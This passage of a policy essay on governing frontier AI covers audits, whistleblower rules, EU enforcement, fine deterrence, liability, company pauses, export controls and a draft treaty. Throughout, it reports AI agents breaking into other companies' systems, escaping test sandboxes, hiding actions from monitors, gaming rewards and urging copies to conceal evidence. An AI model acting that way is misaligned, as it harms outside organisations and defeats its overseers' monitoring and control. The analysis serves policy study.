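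The larger limitation is that the audit covers only compliance with the law's framework requirements, so the auditor checks whether the company has a framework and follows it. A company whose framework sets a threshold far too high can still get a good report by following it. OpenAI's framework had no threshold for the fault that led the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so this kind of audit might have found nothing wrong if OpenAI had released the model anyway.

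Two Californian laws from 2026 cover both legal compliance and safety. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with the law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 creates a framework for *independent verification organisations*, which can assess whether a system is safe. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test it had promised, while a verification organisation could also conclude that the company had chosen the wrong tests.

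SB 53 itself requires no audit, and neither law changes that. California Assembly records show that an earlier draft would have required one every year from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement. On 18 November 2026 Newsom recommended making independent testing and verification compulsory throughout training, development and deployment. He also wants the state to set minimum safety standards, which would give auditors a firmer benchmark than a company's own policy.

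The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. PYMNTS points out that the accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. It may still do some good, because a board can act on problems an auditor reports, but a company that ignored the findings would break no law.

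Even a well-paid and honest auditor needs a method. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposed federal framework, found that no agreed methods exist for evaluating loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Under the proposal, a federal testing centre would develop them later with the companies it evaluates. Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with bank records under settled rules. An AI auditor can check logs and signatures in much the same way, but would have to rely on contested research to judge whether a model is likely to escape its developer's control.

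### Employees who report danger

Employees often know about a problem before auditors do. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If a dismissed employee shows that the warning contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The employee can ask a court to block the retaliation while the case continues, and may recover legal fees.

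The dispute is mostly about who gets this protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The statute covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and the California Legislature's analysis of the bill confirms that legislators removed contractors from coverage. A product engineer who finds logs showing that agents have been leaving their test environment may not be covered, although a safety researcher who finds them is.

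Other employees keep some protection, so "illusion" is too strong. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law intact and mentions the right of employees outside the narrow group to report violations of SB 53 itself. But they lack specific protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. This gap matters because, as the summer showed, a model can break into another company's computers without clearly triggering a reporting duty. SB 53's new protections also don't cover an employee who goes to the press, although the European Commission learned of some incidents that way.

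New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and inform directors every quarter, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents these requirements as going further than California. Illinois appears to offer employees less in one respect, because, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and the Illinois law does not allow private lawsuits under it. Connecticut has passed a narrower law that concentrates on internal reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

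### The EU's powers, in order

The AI Office has stronger powers than any of the three states. Mondaq describes how it can escalate a case against the provider of a general-purpose model:

1. The Office requests information. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines.
2. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself.
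3. It can require the company to correct the problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.
4. The Commission can fine the company for an intentional or negligent breach, taking into account how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

A company can face a fine before the enforcement process ends. If it ignores an information request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation, it risks the same maximum fine as a company that breaks the safety rules, so it cannot avoid the risk of a fine by stalling. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can also file complaints about the model's developer, which gives the Office another source of information.

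For ChatGPT and other AI systems that a company builds on its own model, the Office can also inspect the company's premises and interview people.

In late 2026, the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic was still at the first stage. An evaluation would test the Office's expertise, since its staff would face the same difficulties as other testers, including models that can tell when they are being tested. A restriction would be easier to impose, because the Office could keep a badly documented model off the market without proving exactly what was wrong with it. But the restriction would apply only to the European market, so a model that its developer used internally in California could still attack a European company over the internet.

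### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. Let G be the gain from a breach, F the fine, and p the probability that an authority discovers the breach and imposes the fine. The fine deters the company only if

pF > G

A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53, in about 13 minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. If applying a safeguard properly would delay a new model by two weeks, and the model would bring in $4 billion a year, the company would gain about $153 million (4 billion × 14/365) by skipping the safeguard.

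| | Maximum fine | Expected fine if p is 10% | Value of p needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | Impossible |
| New York or Illinois, a later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | Impossible |
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | $120 million | 13% |

Even if a fine under SB 53 were certain, it would be less than 1% of the gain. California's attorney general would have to prove at least 154 separate violations for the fines to exceed the gain, and the statute does not explain how to count violations. Legislators knew they were lowering the fine, because the Legislature's analysis lists a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Restoring the $10 million maximum would reduce the number of violations needed to 16.

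This example makes SB 53's penalties look too weak in one respect. Most of the law's requirements, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident, cost little to meet, so a company saves little by refusing. A fine of $1 million, plus the embarrassment of a lawsuit, is probably enough to make a large company file its paperwork. Those penalties are less likely to make a company reveal something that would damage its share price or delay a profitable model.

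The EU's fine could deter the breach in the example, but only if the Commission were likely enough to find out. If p, the chance of discovery, is 10%, the expected fine is $33 million less than the gain. Discovery is far from certain, and PYMNTS reports that some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into never noticed. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum fine. If a typical fine were a quarter of the maximum, p would have to exceed 51% to deter the breach.

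### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, should in principle deal with large risks better than a fixed fine, because the amount owed grows with the damage. The state laws do little to extend liability. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that California traded away liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. New York and Illinois don't allow private lawsuits under their laws. Victims can still try to sue under ordinary law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

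Liability gets weaker once the harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose that a catastrophe would cause $2 trillion in damage and that the company's assets are worth $200 billion. A safety measure costs $1 billion a year and lowers the annual probability of the catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%:

benefit to society = 0.001 × $2 trillion = $2 billion

benefit to the company = 0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million

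Society gains twice what the measure costs, but the company saves only a fifth of that cost, because it can't pay more than it has. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. The larger the possible disaster, the smaller the share of the damage the company takes into account.

If the harm is irreversible, liability may fail altogether. Nobody can compensate the dead, and after an extinction there would be no court, claimant or company. Managers would die too, so they have a reason to be careful apart from the law. But a manager who believes that a competitor will take the same risk anyway may conclude that holding back would save nobody.

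Governments could make companies bear more of the cost in advance, for example by requiring insurance. An insurer that covered the whole $2 trillion would have to charge at least $4 billion a year when the risk is 0.2% and $2 billion when it is 0.1%. The safety measure would then cut the premium by $2 billion, so the company would buy the measure. But probably no private insurer could pay out $2 trillion, and if the policy covered only $20 billion, the measure would cut the premium by just $20 million. The insurer would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, which is no easier for an insurer than for a regulator.

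Licensing works differently because a company must satisfy a regulator before it acts, whatever its assets. Illinois will have a requirement resembling a licence from January 2027, when a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, but not the safety of its models. A company that operates without filing one risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. A real safety licence would require officials to decide whether a model was safe enough, and the tests and safety cases they would rely on have weaknesses.

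Governments could also penalise near misses, which happen more often than catastrophes and leave the company still able to pay the fine. Suppose the company has two near misses a year and the same $1 billion measure would prevent one of them. A fine of more than $1 billion per near miss would make the measure worth buying, and the EU's maximum fine of $1.2 billion is just high enough.

Such fines, however, encourage companies to hide near misses or avoid looking for them. If authorities discover only a tenth of the near misses a company conceals, and fine it $1.2 billion for each one they discover, concealing a near miss costs it $120 million on average. It will report a near miss only if the penalty for reporting is lower. Preventing one near miss a year therefore saves the company at most $120 million, so it will not spend $1 billion on a measure that does this. The fine would justify the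 measure only if authorities discovered more than 83% of concealed near misses.

Under these assumptions, doubling the chance of discovery has the same effect as doubling the fine, and there is more room to raise the chance of discovery. Auditors, protected employees and tamper-proof logs can all raise p. Lower penalties for prompt reports would also help, since reported incidents can warn others. SB 53 makes little use of near misses because it mostly requires reports only after injury or catastrophic harm. Newsom's November recommendations include wider incident reporting, which could begin to change this.

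### How long the cycle takes

Newsom published his recommendations four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is fast for a government, but the Legislature still has to act on them. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, so a law signed in September 2027 could apply from January 2028, about 18 months after the attack. The first audits under Illinois's law also begin in 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right, a superhuman AI researcher will probably have existed for some months by then.

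A delay of 18 months is uncomfortable but tolerable for present systems. The intrusions did limited damage, the developers could repair their test environments, and OpenAI tightened its controls within weeks without waiting for a new law. With an advanced system, there might not be time for a second attempt. Shorter deadlines would help only a little, because even a report filed within 72 hours comes after the incident. This cycle helps against an irreversible failure only if smaller failures come first and people respond to them in time.

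Someone would also have to detect those smaller failures. The victim of the July attack had announced it publicly four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably behind it. A more capable system might hide an intrusion from both its developer and its victim, and then no reporting deadline would start to run.

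## Powers and agreements to slow or stop development

Audits and fines mostly address what a company has already done. If a project looks dangerous while it is still under way, the company's managers are currently best placed to stop it. Managers used that power several times in 2026. Governments also intervened, but with weaker legal authority.

### The pauses of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each job and restarted those that met its new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading developer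 slowing a model specifically over its hacking abilities.

OpenAI wasn't quite consistent about its reasons. In its announcement, it cited both the attack and the evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, but according to Fortune (2026) it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Anthropic's pauses followed break-ins by its own models.

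| Company | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face attack and evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New security and safety requirements in place |
| OpenAI | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error in September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Repairs after OpenAI's own agents tested the defences |
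| Anthropic | Break-ins during tests | Outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models | Over by 31 August | New rules for partners, including live monitoring |
| Anthropic | The same | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Software that blocks escape attempts |

None of these pauses stopped all of a company's work. OpenAI said its August measures were not a pause on all research, training or products, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similarly limited steps.

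Anthropic had also slowed down before the summer's incidents became public, which shows that companies sometimes do so without a public scandal. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model started gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Around the same time it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they could return only once their teams had met set criteria.

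The weak point of a pause is the decision that it is safe to restart, which OpenAI made itself even though it wanted to resume. During its September pause, its test agents escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

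A rough calculation shows why companies find short pauses much easier than long ones. Suppose the tasks that frontier models can complete double in length every four months. A company that stops entirely for t months while its rivals carry on falls behind by a factor of

2^(t/4)

After a two-week pause, the rivals' models can do tasks about 8% longer than before. After a six-month pause, they can do tasks 2.8 times as long. The actual pauses were partial, so rivals probably gained less than this, although OpenAI complained of "great cost" and delays to its research.

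### Why companies don't stop together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to work with other countries on the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown of automated AI development would require. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that this is a request to prepare, not to slow down now.

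The signatories explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both stopped. If that is right, an agreement needs penalties, because each company would gain by cheating. But a company that thinks carrying on will probably end in disaster has no reason to cheat if it is sure its rivals have stopped. Such a company needs reliable information about its rivals much more than it needs the threat of penalties. How strict an agreement has to be therefore depends partly on how dangerous companies think it is to carry on, and they disagree about that.

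Amodei took the argument further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) say a new phase of the debate began with the essay, which they describe as a call to slow capabilities deliberately until safety research catches up. According to the news agency ANI, the essay proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

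AI companies that agree to delay their next models take a legal risk, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement, and a delay restricts what they sell. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Shared test methods or security standards would be easier to defend than a shared timetable.

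Companies can lobby together for a law that binds all of them, which is roughly what the letter's signatories did. Anthropic asks for a "lawful, verifiable, effective" mechanism, and the word "lawful" suggests that it doesn't want to rely on a private pact.

### What the White House has stopped so far

In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Claude Mythos. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials seemed to worry that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both new customers and the government. The White House had no statutory authority to block a model and had published no threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have worsened its relationship with the administration. Dean Ball, a former adviser to that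 administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

The next intervention came at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

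The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China. It is doubtful that the method works for a chatbot. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export only if the technology is "released". A chatbot's customers see the model's answers but never its weights or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call that a release. The department could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a program in machine-readable form, and the same rules still do not treat handing over such a program as this kind of export.

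The facts were also disputed, and outsiders had no way to tell who was right. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, claimed that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

The department first let selected organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). OpenAI was also affected, and had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026).

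Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary system in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a congressman asked about companies that might not volunteer, Kessler replied that they now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution. Developers who don't volunteer therefore risk having their models restricted, though a court might not uphold the restriction.

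The June order shows that a government can cut off customers' access to a frontier model in an evening. It did not stop development, because under its terms Anthropic's American staff could have kept using the models and training their successors. An order of this kind would have little effect on a company that kept an advanced system for its own research and had only American citizens and permanent residents working on it.

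### The bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in July 2026 would strengthen federal rules. According to Benedetto and Lewis (2026), the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require advanced developers to be transparent, undergo independent evaluation and report incidents. Fist, Khan and colleagues add in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the act covers internal use. Developers would have to explain how they review risks before using a model internally, send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of those risks, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Much of this resembles the laws in California and Illinois.

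The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. This ability is useful because a company needs to stop hundreds of agents at once after an intrusion. But someone must first decide to use it, and in July OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents were probably responsible for an attack.

Neither bill was law when Americans elected a new Congress in November. Any that the old Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to introduce them again. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the Democrats' gains at no fewer than 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat backed a bill, the numbers would be difficult:

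| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 40 |

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes. He cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and several Republican senators have pushed for action. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could survive his veto. Congress could still add smaller measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence budget. It could also call company staff to testify under oath about what they are training and how much computing power they use.

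A ban on superintelligence would go much further than either July bill. Wiblin expects "ban superintelligence" to become the rallying cry if an incident shocks the public more than the Hugging Face attack did. He wants people to draft good legislation beforehand, because legislators acting in anger may know little about the subject and have little concern for sparing companies. That advice is sensible whether or not one supports a ban. A statute would have to specify how to recognise a forbidden project before it succeeds, which the slogan leaves open.

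### Talks between governments

An American law would not bind a Chinese developer. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. The channel could stop either side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but neither has agreed to limit the AI it builds.

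Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Several European organisations urged the EU to support it, according to Uuk's summary of their open letter. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators but cannot legally bind them. If the new board works the same way, it could spread warnings and common standards but could not order anyone to stop developing AI.

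The EU renewed its push for a global pact after the American elections, hoping that a weakened Trump would make agreement more likely. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, sees an opening in the new Congress but expects the work to take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, but so far the EU is still looking for a forum in which to negotiate.

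### The MIRI researchers' draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most useful document on what such negotiations would have to settle. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of more capable general AI until it could proceed safely. People could keep using existing systems.

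The draft would bar anyone from using more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model, or more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing one. It would allow training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if the developer declared them and accepted monitoring. These limits are far stricter than present law. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used about 38 times the proposed maximum for training, and even DeepSeek-V3, which falls below the European threshold, used more than three times that maximum.

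To enforce those limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth roughly half a million dollars in 2025, would have to be in a registered and monitored facility. The two numbers fit together. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and might average 40% of that in training, so 16 of them manage about 6.4 × 10^15:

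10^24 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

Someone with the largest cluster allowed without registration would therefore need five years to break the main limit, but only 18 days to reach the level that requires a declaration. Someone who hid 1,600 chips could break the main limit in 18 days, so the agreement depends on finding clusters of that size.

These limits, like the thresholds in current laws, would weaken as training methods improved. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years 10^24 FLOP would achieve what now takes 2.7 × 10^25. The draft therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on training with scattered or ordinary hardware. This ban is the draft's most intrusive part because it restricts what scientists may study and publish. It is also harder to enforce than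 a limit on chips, which inspectors can count, because one person can develop an idea for a better algorithm without writing it down.

A technical body would inspect declared sites and could demand inspections of suspicious ones. Members would share intelligence, protect whistleblowers and keep AI chips away from states that refused to join. If a country or group went ahead anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military force. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. To deter anyone, the coalition would need to be right about what was happening inside a foreign data centre, and to be believed. A mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed state could cause the kind of disaster the agreement is meant to prevent.

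### What inspectors could verify

The draft relies on simple methods wherever it can, because the more elegant ones are not ready.

| What inspectors need to know | Method | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Where large data centres are | Satellite images, electricity and cooling | In use |
| How many new chips exist and who has them | Inspectors at factories, serial numbers, physical counts | Feasible, but no international system exists |
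| What registered chips are doing | Staff on site, access to code and logs | Feasible in a crude form, at a high cost in secrecy |
| The same, without exposing secrets | Secure hardware, re-running samples of the work | Research |
| Whether small hidden clusters exist | Intelligence, tip-offs, surprise inspections | In use elsewhere, with an unknown rate of misses |
| Whether scientists are doing banned research | Interviews and whistleblowers | Untested for AI |

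The first two rows are the strongest, because the supply chain is narrow. A few factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Chips already sold are harder to trace, especially smuggled ones.

Checking what a chip computes is the main research problem. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips should occasionally store a snapshot of the weights they are training. The developer would declare each training run in a detailed record. Inspectors would compare snapshots from a sample of chips with the record and repeat short stretches of the training to check whether the record was true, so they would not need to watch every chip all the time. The method requires chips that faithfully store the snapshots and a place that both sides trust for repeating the work. It was designed for training,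 but computation during use now contributes much more to what models can do.

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, include faster development of verification technology among their low-regret measures. The technology would also be useful to governments that never sign a treaty, since a state that can prove it is not building something gives its rivals less reason to rush.

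### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide when to use these powers. Acting early may impose large costs to prevent harm that would never have happened, and waiting for proof may leave no time to act. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the evidence dilemma.

Suppose that slowing down costs C and a catastrophe would cost L. Let q be the probability that the danger is real, and w the probability that, if it is real, a clear warning arrives while people can still respond. Acting now costs C. Someone who waits pays C only if the danger is real and the warning comes in time, and suffers L if the danger is real and it does not. The expected cost of waiting is

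qwC + q(1 − w)L

If the probability of danger (q) is 5% and the chance of a timely warning if the danger is real (w) is 80%, acting early is the better choice only if a catastrophe would be more than 96 times as bad as slowing down. If w is 20%, the threshold falls to about 25 times. The calculation makes early action look better than it is, because it assumes that slowing down eliminates the danger. Still, it shows that two people who agree about the probability of danger can disagree about what to do if only one of them expects a timely warning.

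The evidence from 2026 on w is mixed. The summer's intrusions were a warning, and both companies changed their practices within weeks. But Anthropic admits that its audits before release missed misalignment this severe. It learned of its own models' break-ins only when it checked old tests after OpenAI's disclosure.

A warning is also useless if nobody can act on it, so preparation increases w. A chip register or a tested inspection method takes years to build but costs little compared with a halt. This is the best argument for the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and people who think a slowdown today would be a mistake can accept it.

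Fist and colleagues are close to that position. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they look for measures that would be worth taking even if automated research turned out to be harmless. They would define thresholds at which automated research becomes dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. This would be much less disruptive than a halt, but it assumes that officials can tell risky research from safe research, which is hard because the same experiment often serves both.

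### The case against slowing

One objection to a slowdown is that it would delay medicines, scientific results and growth, and so harm people who are ill now. Bostrom and colleagues made this point about even a precautionary delay. The MIRI draft would keep today's systems available, and companies are still far from using everything those systems can do, so the loss would be smaller than it first seems. But for people who think the danger is remote, the remaining loss is enough reason to refuse a treaty, however it is designed.

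The objection that rivals would not stop is stronger against national measures than against an agreement. Holly Buck, quoted in Transformer, argues that a moratorium on new data centres would change where companies develop AI and who can use it, but would not halt it. The activist Aaron Regunberg replies that the moratorium is only a means of forcing the industry to accept democratic control. It could do that if companies cannot easily build elsewhere.

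Fist and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China, which would give it time to manage the risks and more influence in negotiations. But the lead would have to be secure. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government can steal the weights of American models, in which case American progress would speed up AI development in both countries. A bigger lead could also persuade China that any agreement would lock in its inferior position.

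The hardest objection to answer is that a body with the power to inspect every data centre and ban lines of research could favour some companies, spy on others or outlast the emergency that justified it. The June order gives this worry some support. When the administration sent the letter, it was fighting Anthropic in court over the company's exclusion from Pentagon work. It reportedly had no plans to treat comparable models the same way, and the defence secretary celebrated. Nobody could check the order's merits against a published standard. Days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but only with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

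Advocates of a slowdown reply that the alternative also concentrates power. If one company or state builds a superintelligence that it can control, it may not need to answer to anyone, and no court could review what it did. This reply is good if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, governments would have powers of inspection well before the danger they are meant to prevent, which might never come. A statute with clear criteria, appeals and an expiry date would reduce the risk of a national government abusing these powers, but an international body would be much harder to hold to account.

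### Speed against reach

The fastest of these powers have the narrowest coverage. Under OpenAI's August rules, its monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. That is fast enough for many failures, but it applies to only one company and depends on the monitoring detecting the problem. The Commerce Department took only hours to restrict Anthropic's models, but could do little about how Anthropic's American staff used them.

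Only an agreement that included both the United States and China would cover most of the developers who could build an advanced system soon, but it would also take the longest to reach. After years of negotiation, states began signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, and it took another 20 months to enter into force. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a similar delay starting today would be too long. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their draft agreement would work technically if states adopted it immediately, but that the political will did not exist. They added that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective if states delayed.

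## Whether safety research on present models carries over

The main reason to slow AI development is to give safety research time to catch up. Researchers can experiment only on models that exist, so the extra time is worth more if their findings will still apply to an advanced system. The argument that they will has three premises:

1. Advanced systems will resemble present ones closely enough for the same methods to apply.
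2. The dangerous failures of advanced systems will appear earlier, in a milder form, in weaker models.
3. Safety methods will improve with practice, as they have in other industries.

### If the technology changes

In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Gauthier questioned whether advanced systems would resemble the ones researchers were studying. He compared the systems being studied to the more than 100,000 horses in New York in the 1890s. Their manure threatened public health, and a sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove it. Then cars replaced horses, and the problem disappeared. Other problems remained but needed new solutions. Horses and cars both hit pedestrians, but the precautions against runaway horses look nothing like airbags or traffic lights. Gauthier thought safety researchers could similarly work on a problem that a new technology will remove, or solve a lasting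 problem with a method that works only on the old technology.

He listed features of machine learning that might not last, including training a system before deploying it, learning through small adjustments to parameters, reinforcement learning, dividing work into separate tasks, and having a designer specify the possible actions in advance. He expected most of the list to be obsolete within decades.

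Eight years later, the results are mixed. Developers still adjust weights and train models before releasing them, and they rely heavily on reinforcement learning. But a single model now does many tasks, and an agent that writes its own commands has no fixed list of actions. Some of the research Gauthier discussed tested agents in tiny artificial grid worlds, and a developer can learn little from those tests about a model that breaks into company networks.

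The main alignment method of the time has lasted better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The method dates from 2017, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) still described it as a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT. The problem of agents scoring well in unintended ways has also lasted. It led to the boat that went round in circles collecting points, and apparently also to the attack on Hugging Face.

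The strength of Gauthier's objection now depends on when advanced systems arrive. If they arrive in 2027 or soon after, they will probably be close descendants of today's models. Much present work could be wasted if they take decades, or if scaling up current approaches will not produce general intelligence, as most of the AI researchers surveyed in 2025 thought. Even under the short forecasts, the technology could change, because AI systems that do research might quickly find a new approach.

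### Failures that appear early and failures that may not

Several failures that safety researchers once discussed mainly in theory now occur in commercial products. Models exploit faulty scoring, recognise when they are being tested, and have tried to get other copies of themselves to conceal evidence. This is good evidence that some failures appear early enough for researchers to study them before they do irreversible harm.

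Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, argued in 2022 that alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. He worried that companies would use alignment techniques to make their products extremely cautious and inoffensive, and that people annoyed by those products would turn against alignment itself. He still thought that applying the techniques to present models could ground empirical work. Stephen Casper, who works on interpretability, said in reply that he was not objecting and mainly wanted more emphasis on that last point. He found it very hard to imagine people making near-term applications go well without developing tools that would help with more dangerous systems. Safe self-driving cars, for example, require better ways to detect and handle unusual situations, and a good recommender system has to distinguish what people truly want from what they seem to want.

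Christiano answered that two of the failures he most feared would hardly matter in a self-driving car. In the first, a system understands the world in concepts very different from ours and answers questions by predicting what a person would say instead of what is true. Engineers can correct this in a car because they can find out what was really on the road. In the second, a system understands that people are evaluating it and behaves differently once it believes it is free to act.

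Casper replied that any misaligned model must have some inputs that make it behave badly, so a tool that finds hidden misalignment should find ordinary faults too. Another participant in the discussion countered that a tool for detecting whether a model is hiding what it knows would not make self-driving cars safer, because a car that drives badly is not choosing to. Casper accepted that strengthening a method in general differs from refining it for one purpose. A better general method for finding dangerous inputs could help with both cars and advanced systems, while a refined lie detector might help only with systems that can lie.

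Evaluation awareness has become common in commercial models since 2022, and researchers can study it there, which supports Casper's view in one respect. But Christiano worked on theory because he feared that these problems would be hard to study until shortly before they became catastrophic. They may therefore have appeared long before they become catastrophic, or only shortly before.

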